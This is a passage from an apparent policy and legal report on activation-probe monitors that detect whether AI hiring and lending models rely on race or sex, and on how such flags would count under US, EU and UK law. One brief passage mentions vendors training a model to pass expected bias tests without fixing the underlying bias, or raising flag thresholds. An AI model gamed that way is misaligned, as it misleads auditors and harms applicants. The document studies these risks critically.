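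The employer could also use these labels to train a probe that predicts reliance directly. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) gives some idea of how many examples that would take. Reducing the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the AUROC of probes for harmful replies and high-stakes situations by a few hundredths. For probes that detect whether a model followed the user's instructions, the drop was as much as 0.21. Reliance may be more like instruction-following, because it depends on how the model uses what it reads.

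Collecting reliant examples could take a lot of computation. If half of the 590 training examples should be reliant and 3% of decisions are, the employer would have to test about 9,800 applications to find the 295 it needs. Running each application with five names from each of two groups would bring the total to about 98,000 runs of the model.

A monitor calibrated this way has the same weaknesses as the name swap. Suppose a model infers from an applicant's Howard University degree that he is Black, and rejects him because of his race. Changing his name leaves Howard on the résumé, so the model rejects him again and the employer labels the decision "unaffected". If the monitor correctly flags the decision, the employer counts the flag as a false alarm and raises the threshold. The monitor would then miss cases like this one, which are the reason to look inside the model.

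The swap may also wrongly label a decision as reliant on race, for example when a model rejects an applicant because a name suggests a poor background. A race monitor that gave that decision a low score would then appear to have missed a case.

Changing colleges, hobbies and dialect as well as names would reduce these problems. The employer should report a separate detection rate for each kind of cue, because results can differ between cues, as Tonneau and colleagues found. Using neutralised re-runs as labels would not solve the problem, because the reliance score estimates the effect of neutralising, and the two could match perfectly even if the attribute direction were wrong.

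Testers could also train a copy of the model to favour certain groups or colleges, so that they know which decisions should depend on group or college. But a deliberately added bias may be easier to detect than one the model acquired by itself.

### How often a flag would be right

The reliability of a flag depends on how often decisions rely on protected attributes, as well as on the monitor's accuracy. The table is based on 10,000 decisions, with an invented detection rate of 80% and an invented false-alarm rate of 2%. Both rates are better than those of the agent monitors described above.

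| Share of decisions that are reliant | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Reliant decisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,200 | 170 | 88% | 300 |
| 3% | 240 | 194 | 55% | 60 |
| 0.5% | 40 | 199 | 17% | 10 |

In the middle row, 300 decisions are reliant and the monitor catches 240 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 9,700, which adds 194 false alarms, so slightly more than half of its flags are correct. If only 0.5% of decisions are reliant, about five out of six flags are wrong, even with the same detection and false-alarm rates.

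The top row uses the share of pairs in which Llama 3.1 8B gave the two candidates different answers in Gao and colleagues' experiment, though some of those differences may have been due to chance. Flags are most trustworthy when the model is badly biased. As the employer reduces the bias, a growing share of the flags will be false, and reviewers may start to dismiss them.

A change in the applications would make this worse. In Munigety's experiment, the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 3% when the sentences had unfamiliar content and to 4% when he reworded them. If the hiring monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 4%, the share of its flags that were correct in the middle row would fall from 55% to 38%.

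One way to reduce false alarms is to require a second, independent test to agree. Munigety combined his probe with a simple program that parsed the sentence, which eliminated false alarms in his first tests. But when he assumed that the program failed on 5% of queries, requiring agreement lost some real detections, and the probe alone became the better choice. A hiring monitor could use a name swap as the second test, but it would miss more proxies.

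### Pooling scores over many decisions

Even when single flags are unreliable, their total can be informative. If the employer knows the monitor's error rates, it can estimate how many decisions are reliant:

share reliant = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the middle row of the table, the monitor flags 434 of 10,000 decisions, so the estimate is (4.34% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 3.0%. In the bottom row it flags 239, which gives 0.5%. Sampling error would be roughly half a percentage point either way, so the employer could tell the two situations apart without knowing which flags were correct.

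The estimate depends on accurate error rates. If the false-alarm rate had risen unnoticed from 2% to 3%, the monitor in the bottom row would flag about 339 decisions and the estimate would be 1.8%, more than three times the true figure. Collecting more decisions reduces random error but cannot correct errors caused by an outdated false-alarm rate or by an attribute direction that overlaps with experience.

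Pooling can also show whether the effects favour one group. Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores pairs of candidates who received the same answer. If b pairs favoured one group and c pairs the other, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

With the estimated counts for Llama 3.1 8B (2,180 and 1,460), the statistic is about 142, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Any one of those differences might have been due to chance, but chance differences would have split roughly evenly between the two counts. An employer could apply the same test to the logged cases it has re-run under other names.

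Averaging the reliance scores by job, office or week could help find the source of a problem. A jump in the average after someone edits the prompt would be a good reason to inspect the prompt.

### Monitors that count outcomes

Other monitors use only the decisions and never look inside the model. One is FairMon, which Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) built for decisions such as lending and hiring. The user writes a fairness rule in a specification language called RTLola and connects the program to a stream of records. A rule might require the interview rates of two groups to stay within a chosen distance, ε:

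|P(interview | group 1) − P(interview | group 2)| ≤ ε

FairMon updates the probabilities as records arrive, using either the full history or a recent window, and warns the user when the difference exceeds ε. It plots the rates and marks each violation with a red bar. When there are few records, the user can have the program start from an assumed rate and adjust it gradually, so that the first few decisions don't trigger a warning.

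Baumeister and colleagues demonstrated FairMon on past records from COMPAS, a US tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and on the EU's public database of content-moderation decisions. A graph of the EU data shows that in December 2025, Google Play consistently automated more than 90% of its decisions on reported Italian and English content. The share for German content often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends, and the graph doesn't show why.

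FairMon requires each person's group as input, which employers may not have. Some rules also require the true outcome. For COMPAS, this meant waiting two years to see whether a person reoffended. An employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so it could not fully check a rule that compares error rates.

Outcome monitors work with any model, including scorecards, decision trees and models that an employer can reach only through an interface. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* shows how to attach a statistical guarantee to the estimate after every decision. These monitors cannot show whether a gap between groups comes from reliance on race, reliance on a proxy or a difference in qualifications.

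Running both kinds of monitor would help explain why the gap in interview rates between racial groups has widened. If the average reliance score for race rises in the same week, the model has probably begun to use race more. If only the gap widens, the applicants may have changed, or the model may be using a proxy for race without representing race itself.

### Who can see the activations?

An employer that buys access to a commercial model usually receives its answers and perhaps their probabilities, but not its activations. It could instead run an open model on its own computers, as Karvonen and Marks did, but it would need the equipment and staff. Many employers would have to depend on their hiring software vendor or the model's developer to run the monitor.

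A developer could return a reliance score with every answer, but it would need to know that the request was a hiring decision, which attributes to check and what the employer's cut-off was. A hiring vendor that hosts its own model already knows most of this, so it is better placed to run the monitor. However, reporting many flags would make the vendor's product look faulty, and the vendor could reduce the number by raising the threshold for a flag.

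Outside auditors could check the vendor's work if they had white-box access. Cyberey and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Casper and colleagues that access to weights, activations and gradients lets auditors search for problems more widely and understand what causes undesirable behaviour. Cyberey and colleagues add that vendors may train a model to pass the tests they expect without fixing the underlying problem. For example, a vendor could train a hiring model to ignore names, but the model might still infer race from applicants' colleges.

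The claim that activations reveal more is open to a theoretical objection. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that a model calculates its activations from its input, so someone with the whole input and unlimited computing power gains no information by reading them. An auditor who could re-run the model without limit might find every input that changes its decision.

Real auditors have limited time, and the information can be hard to extract without access to the model's internals. When Goodfire asked Llama 3.1 8B to identify personal information in text, the model scored 51% on a combined measure of missed items and false alarms. A probe on the same model's activations scored 96%. White-box access was useful but not essential, because a smaller text model fine-tuned for the task found at least as much personal information as the probe on Goodfire's measures.

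The credit experiment by Cyberey and colleagues is more relevant to bias. A test with strongly gendered names supported its steering result. An auditor could have run that test without access to the activations, but might not have known it was worth running.

Companies also have practical reasons to refuse access. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, and activations recorded from real applications may contain personal information. An auditor could run the tests on the company's own computers and take away only the scores, but the company would then control the equipment and possibly which model the auditor sees.

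A company might also dispute the findings. Cyberey and colleagues note that Casper and colleagues did not provide a concrete method for white-box audits. When Cyberey and colleagues used their own method, the legal model's racial-bias score depended heavily on which steering direction they chose. An auditor would need to make such choices before seeing the results, and the company should be able to repeat the test.

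A monitor has to read activations on every decision, so running one would require more than occasional audit access. The vendor could run the monitor while an auditor periodically repeats the name swaps, checks the attribute directions and measures the error rates. The auditor would also need to return after each model update, because the old threshold may no longer be valid.

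## What would a flag prove under anti-discrimination law?

A flag is evidence about how a model reached its answer, but a claimant has to prove something about an employer, a lender or a hospital. US law allows two main kinds of claim. Disparate treatment claims concern the reason for a decision, so a flag is directly relevant. Disparate impact claims concern a practice's effect on a group, and a claimant can win without showing that any decision relied on a protected attribute.

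### The reason for a rejection

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes it unlawful to refuse to hire someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers seldom admit to such a reason, so courts allow claimants to prove it indirectly. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) in Mobley v. Workday, a case about hiring software, sets out the usual elements. The claimant must belong to a protected group, be qualified for the job and have suffered an adverse decision. Also, either similar people outside the group must have fared better, or other circumstances must suggest discrimination.

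A flag could be one of those circumstances. Its weight depends on how strong a causal link the law requires, and Title VII has two standards. Since 1991, claimants have been able to establish a violation by showing that the trait was "a motivating factor", even if other factors played a part. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway doesn't have to pay damages or hire the person, but the court can still declare the practice unlawful, order changes and award legal fees.

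The stricter standard is but-for cause, meaning that the decision would have been different without the trait. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court described the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes, and noted that a decision can have several but-for causes. Claimants must meet this standard under the federal law on age discrimination at work (Gross v. FBL Financial Services, 2009) and under Section 1981, an 1866 law on race and contracts (Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media, 2020).

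These rules also protect majority groups. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a higher burden for majority-group claimants. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested mostly favoured Black and female candidates, so a flag could equally support a claim by a White man.

### From a reliance score to a legal cause

The but-for test closely resembles researchers' definition of reliance. The table shows three hypothetical applicants whom a model rejected because their margin for "Yes" was below zero. The swap column assumes that the two groups lie equally far from the neutral point, on opposite sides, and that the margin changes at a steady rate.

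| Applicant | Margin | Reliance score for race | Margin after neutralising | Margin after a swap | Closest legal standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | But-for cause |
| Y | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | But-for cause, but only the swap reveals it |
| Z | −2.0 | −0.3 | −1.7 | −1.4 | Motivating factor at most |

Applicant Y's case shows why a flip under neutralising does not fully match the legal test. A court would ask how the employer would have treated someone of another race, but neutralising sets race to a midpoint between two races, which does not correspond to any real applicant. A flip can also mislead a court if the attribute direction overlaps with the model's representation of experience.

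Applicant Z would have lost the interview anyway, but race still counted against them. This case resembles the motivating-factor standard with a same-decision defence. The statute sets no minimum size for a motivating factor, and a model that encodes race will rarely produce a score of exactly zero. An expert would therefore have to explain which scores are too small to matter. Comparing the score with the effects of random directions would give the court a reasonable baseline.

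It is less certain that a contribution to a margin counts as a motive. Four justices in Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins (1989) said that sex plays a motivating part in an employment decision if the employer, asked for its reasons at the moment of the decision, would truthfully give sex as one of them. A monitor takes its reading at that moment, but it measures the model's sensitivity to a representation, and the employer may not have known about that sensitivity.

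If the model only made a recommendation to a human recruiter, the claimant must also show that the recruiter followed it. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of indirect causation in Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), where a manager relied on reports from supervisors who were hostile to a military reservist. But those supervisors intended to harm the reservist, and a claimant would have trouble proving that a language model had such an intent.

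### Can a model without intent commit disparate treatment?

The best argument that a flag can prove discrimination comes from City of Los Angeles v. Manhart (1978). The city's water department made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The generalisation was true and the department bore women no ill will, but the Supreme Court held that it had discriminated, since each woman would have paid less if she had been a man. In Johnson Controls (1991), the court added that an employer's good motives do not make an openly sex-based policy neutral. A screening model that lowers women's scores because sex predicted something in its training data does much the same as the pension fund.

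However, the department in Manhart had adopted a rule that named sex. An employer that installs a language model has adopted no such rule, and may have told the model to ignore sex. An explicit rule was also at issue in a case that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, settled with iTutorGroup in 2023 for $365,000. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Somebody had to write that rule, so the program itself was evidence of intent, but nobody writes the equivalent rule in a trained network.

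Legal scholars disagree about how far the doctrine extends. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), accept that giving a model the protected attribute as an input can be disparate treatment, but think the doctrine doesn't cover most unintentional bias from data mining. Stephanie Bornstein argues in *Reckless Discrimination* (2017) that an employer who disregards a known risk of bias should count as discriminating intentionally. Pauline Kim argues in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that part of Title VII covers biased algorithms directly, because it forbids employers to "classify" applicants in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex.

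Derek Mobley argued that Workday knew its software had discriminatory effects. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a policy harms a group is not enough to show intent. She left him free to ask to restore them if discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, revealed discriminatory intent.

Logged flags could matter a great deal at that stage. A report of unequal pass rates shows a vendor only an effect. If the vendor also reads a validated report that its model lowers applicants' scores because it classifies them as Black, it learns that race itself is one of the grounds for rejection. Leaving the model running after that would give a claimant a much better argument that the vendor chose to treat people differently by race. No ruling in Mobley settles whether that would be enough. A flag that nobody saw would probably prove little about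 intent.

Judge Lin also raised a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly supplies a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers using it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what the tool was doing. The judge concluded that nobody would be liable unless the law applied to the vendor. White-box evidence could show that a tool worked this way, but proof that the vendor knew would have to come from its emails, test results and monitoring logs.

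### When a neutral factor does all the work

Disparate impact began with Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), in which the Supreme Court struck down a company's high-school diploma and test requirements because they disproportionately excluded Black workers and had not been shown to relate to the work. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarises it, the claimant must show a significant disparity, identify a particular practice and show that it caused the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the claimant can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

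Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a company. Its model rejects everyone with a gap of more than a year in their employment history and selects half of the rest for interviews. If 40% of the women and 15% of the men have such a gap, the model selects 300 women and 425 men. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.71, which is below four-fifths.

A perfect monitor would flag none of these 2,000 decisions. Changing the model's representation of sex would not change any of them, because the model rejects men and women with a gap alike. The women would still have a strong initial case, and the company would have to defend its rule about gaps. Its clean monitoring log would not be a defence, because the log doesn't measure whether a gap predicts poor work.

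Finding the component of the model that penalises employment gaps could still help claimants propose a less harmful alternative. Datta and colleagues' method finds comparable components in simpler programs. Claimants do not need this evidence to sue, because Title VII lets them treat a decision-making process as one practice if they cannot separate its parts.

The opposite mismatch occurred in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where Llama 3.1 8B favored Black names in some decisions and White names in others. These preferences partly cancelled out, so a modest gap between the groups hid a much larger number of changed decisions. Equal totals would not excuse those decisions. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not defend a biased test by pointing to balanced promotions at the end of the process, because Title VII protects individuals.

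### Credit and health care

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The Act does not cover disability, although housing law does for mortgages. Under an unusual rule for age, a statistically sound scoring system may consider an applicant's age but may not count it against an elderly applicant. For a 70-year-old, a monitor would therefore have to treat only a negative reliance score for age as a warning sign.

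The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. According to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the revision removed the "effects test" and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. This makes reliance more important, because disparate treatment is the theory the regulator still accepts.

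The treatment of proxies is therefore crucial. Hinshaw's *The CFPB’s Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B* quotes the proposed official comment, under which neutral criteria are unlawful only if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected characteristic. The final rule follows the proposal largely as written, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

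On that wording, it would usually be lawful to use a model that has learned to penalise a postcode without inferring race from it. The answer is less clear if the model infers race from the postcode and then uses the inferred race. The lender would argue that every input was neutral and that it did not intend to discriminate. The borrower would argue that the model had used race itself, so the exception for neutral criteria does not apply. A reliance score would support the borrower's account of the facts, but a court would still have to choose between the two readings.

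Courts may also reject the CFPB's view of the Act. The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the language about effects found in other statutes. A group of consumer advocates replied in *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that the words "on the basis of" allow disparate-impact claims, and that lenders have long included this analysis in their compliance work. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024. Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

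In health care, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. It applies four older civil-rights laws, which together cover race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability. Rules issued in 2024 extend the ban to tools that support decisions about patients. Courts have disagreed about whether a claim on each ground must meet the standard of the older law it comes from. If so, race is the hardest ground for a patient without evidence of intent, because the Supreme Court held in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that private claimants cannot sue over disparate impact under the older law that covers race.

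A flag could therefore be worth more to a patient than to a job applicant, who can also claim disparate impact. But the patient would also need to show that the model treated comparable patients differently. A model that uses sex to prioritise a woman with a possible ectopic pregnancy has not treated a comparable man worse, whereas one that recommends less pain relief for a broken wrist because the patient is Black has treated comparable patients differently.

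### Who still enforces disparate impact?

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the law on the theory of disparate impact. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. That September, the EEOC instructed its staff in an internal memo to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped by August 2026.

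The EEOC's retreat changes less for AI than it might seem. Even before the order, the agency had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Seyfarth evidently doesn't count the EEOC's suit against iTutorGroup, whose software followed a fixed rule. The agency did file a brief supporting Mobley.

An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. States can act too, and California's legislature has passed a bill to step up enforcement in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). The credit rule faces challenges in two federal courts. A case in Washington, D.C. seeks to vacate it (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association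 of community developers filed the other case in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a group that represents the plaintiffs.

### Mobley v. Workday

The largest test of these rules for hiring software, Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, is still at an early stage. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His résumé lists Morehouse College and a graduation date of 1995, and Judge Lin found it plausible that the software could infer his race and age from those details.

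Her 2024 order also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly given it the task of rejecting candidates. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program, who takes no part in the decision when an employer uses the program to filter out all applicants over 40. She saw no reason in the statutes to treat an automated agent differently from a human one.

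In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age claim. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and in July she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have sided with employers on the disparate impact question, so it may well reach a higher court.

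The ruling most relevant to proxies came on 22 June 2026, when Judge Lin allowed a claim that Workday's software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. The judge also allowed claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday replied that its technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits. If the tools are neural networks, a white-box test could check part of this claim by measuring whether they represent race or disability and whether that representation changes their scores.

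The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. The plaintiffs asked for class certification on 14 September, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed the request on 10 November and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those people, that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, and that the discovery data contains no ages. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

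A runtime log would address the first of these points by recording whom the model had scored. Reliance scores would be relevant to causation, but they would not resolve the objection that the three features are too varied for one class action, since they come from two developers and each employer configures them for itself. An expert might need a separate attribute direction and threshold for each feature.

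Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage any group, whether the company acted as the employers' agent, or whether its screening is necessary for their business.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

Intent matters less in European law. EU directives define direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation, on a ground such as ethnic origin or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Britain's Equality Act 2010 draws the same distinction. An employer can justify indirect discrimination but generally cannot justify direct discrimination unless it is based on age.

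Motive matters little in British direct discrimination law. Eastleigh council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James, aged 61, had to pay, while his wife, also 61, got in free. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held in 1990 that this was direct sex discrimination because he would have swum free if he had been a woman. In Nagarajan v London Regional Transport (1999), the court held that unconscious bias is enough if race had a significant influence on the decision.

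Either case could help a claimant with a high reliance score. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers have been too quick to treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, and that some of it meets the definition of direct discrimination. Philipp Hacker, in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), expects direct discrimination to be rare in machine learning and indirect discrimination to be the usual claim. Much of the disagreement depends on what the model does with its inputs, which a monitor could help establish.

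The ban still applies when a model infers the trait. British law protects people whom an employer treats worse because it wrongly believes they have a protected characteristic, so a model's mistaken inference could also count. Proxies are more difficult, because British courts treat using a proxy as direct discrimination only if it corresponds exactly to the protected characteristic, as pension age did to sex in the Eastleigh case. In Jyske Finans (2017), the EU's Court of Justice found no ethnic discrimination when a Danish lender demanded extra identification from a customer born outside the EU and the Nordic countries, partly because country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

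The same court took a broader view of direct discrimination in CHEZ (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, and at normal height elsewhere. The court held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin, and otherwise might be indirect discrimination.

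White-box evidence could affect whether an employer is allowed to justify a model's decisions. If a model penalises Howard graduates, a British tribunal would probably treat the case as indirect discrimination, because the criterion does not match race exactly, and let the employer try to justify it. If an expert could show that the model turned "Howard" into a representation of race, and that this representation caused the rejection, the claimant could argue that race itself was the ground. If that argument succeeded, the employer could not rely on justification. The argument is untested, and it would depend heavily on what the model's race direction represents.

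European claimants also have an easier time proving discrimination. Under the directives and section 136 of the Equality Act, a claimant must first establish facts from which a court could conclude that discrimination occurred. The other side must then prove that it did not discriminate. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in Royal Mail v Efobi (2021) that the claimant bears the burden of proof at the first step. A flag with a reasonably low error rate might shift the burden even if it could not prove the whole case.

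Secrecy can count against an employer. In Danfoss (1989), the Court of Justice held that if a pay system is wholly opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In Meister (2012), it held that a rejected applicant has no right to see the employer's file on the successful candidate, but that a refusal to disclose anything may help establish a presumption of discrimination. A claimant could use the same reasoning against a company that keeps monitoring records and refuses to produce them.

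A claimant alleging indirect discrimination does not need to explain why a rule or test disadvantages their group. Essop v Home Office (2017) concerned a civil-service test that Black, Asian and older candidates failed more often, for reasons nobody could identify. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants only had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves. Outcome statistics for each group would therefore help such claimants more than any evidence from a model's activations.

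### Would a court accept the evidence?

In US federal courts, the party that offers expert evidence must show that the evidence is, more likely than not, based on sufficient data and reliable methods, soundly applied to the case. Under Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993), judges may consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, whether specialists accept it, its error rate and the standards that govern its use.

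A flag from today's methods would be open to challenge on several of these points. There is substantial research on probes and activation edits, but the hiring and credit experiments described earlier show only average effects, not how often a flag on an individual decision is right. The result can also depend on the choice of method, as it did for the legal model that Cyberey and colleagues tested, so a judge could reasonably ask who chose the steering direction and when.

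Error rates also interact with the standard of proof. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that something is more likely true than not. At the 80% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate assumed earlier, a typical flag meets that standard only if

0.80p > 0.02(1 − p)

where p is the share of all decisions that are reliant. That requires p to be above roughly 2.4%.

An expert would do better to treat the flag as a reason to investigate the claimant's own application. They could neutralise and swap the attribute inside the model, compare the results with those from random directions, change the name in the text, and repeat each run. Agreement between these tests would be much more persuasive than one score. The tests would require the company to have kept the exact model, prompt and settings, since an update can change both the decision and the meaning of the score.

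British employment tribunals do not apply strict rules of evidence, so the parties would mostly argue about how much weight to give a flag. The UK Supreme Court still expects experts to draw on a reliable body of knowledge (Kennedy v Cordia, 2016), and an untested monitor could fall short of that standard.

Courts have decided the leading cases on algorithms without relying on a neural network's activations. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing even though the defendant could not examine how its developer weighed the factors. An Italian court was stricter in a 2020 case about Deliveroo's system for ranking riders, which treated an absence for a strike like any other absence. Deliveroo did not explain in detail how the system worked, and the court found indirect discrimination.

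The closest precedent for reading a model's internals is a Finnish credit case from 2018. A man was refused credit to buy building materials online, and the national discrimination tribunal examined the lender's scorecard. The scorecard gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal could establish this by adding up points, without needing an expert to establish what each number represented. It prohibited the lender from using the method and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

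## Is running such a monitor permitted, or required?

To check that race made no difference to a decision, a monitor has to estimate how the model represents the applicant's race. Laws that keep race out of decisions often also restrict collecting or recording it. Those restrictions can apply when the builder trains the probe on people labelled by race, when the monitor reads a live applicant's activations, and when the company stores the result.

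Personal data is easiest to avoid during training, because a builder can derive the attribute directions from synthetic texts, as Karvonen and Marks did, without knowing any real person's race or sex. Once the monitor is in use, every reading concerns a real person, and a log of these readings amounts to a file of people's inferred traits.

### When an inference becomes sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or certain other traits, unless an exception applies. UK law protects the same "special categories". Sex and age are not among them, so a company can monitor for reliance on either under the ordinary data-protection rules, but it needs an exception to monitor for reliance on race or most disabilities.

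The EU's Court of Justice interprets "reveal" broadly. In OT (2022), it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could disclose the official's sexual orientation. In Meta Platforms (2023), it held that the prohibition applies even if the information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it. In Lindenapotheke (2024), it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data about the customer, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

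Under this approach, a reading that places an applicant on one side of a race direction would probably count as special-category data, even if the probe is wrong. The company could delete the projection and keep only the reliance score. The score reveals less, because a score near zero can mean either that the applicant is near the midpoint or that the model ignores race. But the monitor still has to calculate the projection first, and that counts as processing.

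A screening model encodes race even when nobody is monitoring it, so the Meta ruling, taken literally, might bring ordinary résumé screening under the same prohibition. No court has decided this. Britain's ICO takes a narrower view. Under its guidance, what matters is how certain an inference is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately, so holding a list of surnames is not enough. An organisation that runs a race monitor draws the inference deliberately and would probably be covered on either view.

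The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 has an equality-monitoring exception that lets organisations process data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation to review whether groups receive equal treatment. The exception excludes processing for "measures or decisions with respect to a particular data subject". An employer could therefore use it for an audit or for pooled reliance scores, but probably not to hold back one applicant's rejection.

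The employer could instead argue that the monitor is necessary to meet its legal duty not to discriminate in recruitment, since another exception covers duties under employment law. Necessity would be hard to show because the employer could re-run an application under several names without estimating the applicant's race. It would have to explain what the name swap misses, such as race inferred from a college. Consent is a weak alternative because applicants may feel unable to refuse.

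EU and UK law also restrict fully automated decisions that have significant effects and rely on special-category data. An employer that let the monitor replace a flagged answer automatically might breach this restriction. Sending the case to a person would avoid the problem only if that person really reconsidered it.

### The AI Act's allowance for detecting bias

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The EU has since widened this allowance through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

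The allowance is now in a new Article 4a. DLA Piper explains that a provider of a high-risk system can use it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the purpose effectively. Lewis Silkin (2026) says it covers providers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers (users) of other AI systems. That clearly includes a company that sells hiring software, but an employer using the software should check whether it is covered too. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the safeguards include pseudonymisation, access controls, limits on sharing and timely deletion, and that the amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

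These conditions make it hard to justify training a race probe on real applicants' ethnicity if synthetic texts work as well. A live reading has no synthetic substitute, but the original allowance was for examining the data used to train, validate and test a system. Nobody has established that it also covers checking every applicant. A regulator might decide that a periodic sample is enough and that continuous monitoring is not strictly necessary.

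As of July 2026, a separate proposal to amend the GDPR itself still had to go through the legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Britain has no equivalent of Article 4a.

### Lending data and the self-test privilege

US employers face fewer limits of this kind. The main one is in the Americans with Disabilities Act, which forbids employers to ask applicants about disabilities before making a job offer. A probe can estimate who is disabled without any questions being put to applicants, but an employer that recorded the probe's estimates might have to argue that this was not an inquiry.

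Lenders face a stricter rule. Under Regulation B (CFPB, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*), a lender generally may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exceptions are mortgages and some small-business loans, where other rules require lenders to collect such data. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) described the ban as covering "inquiring about, or noting" these characteristics.

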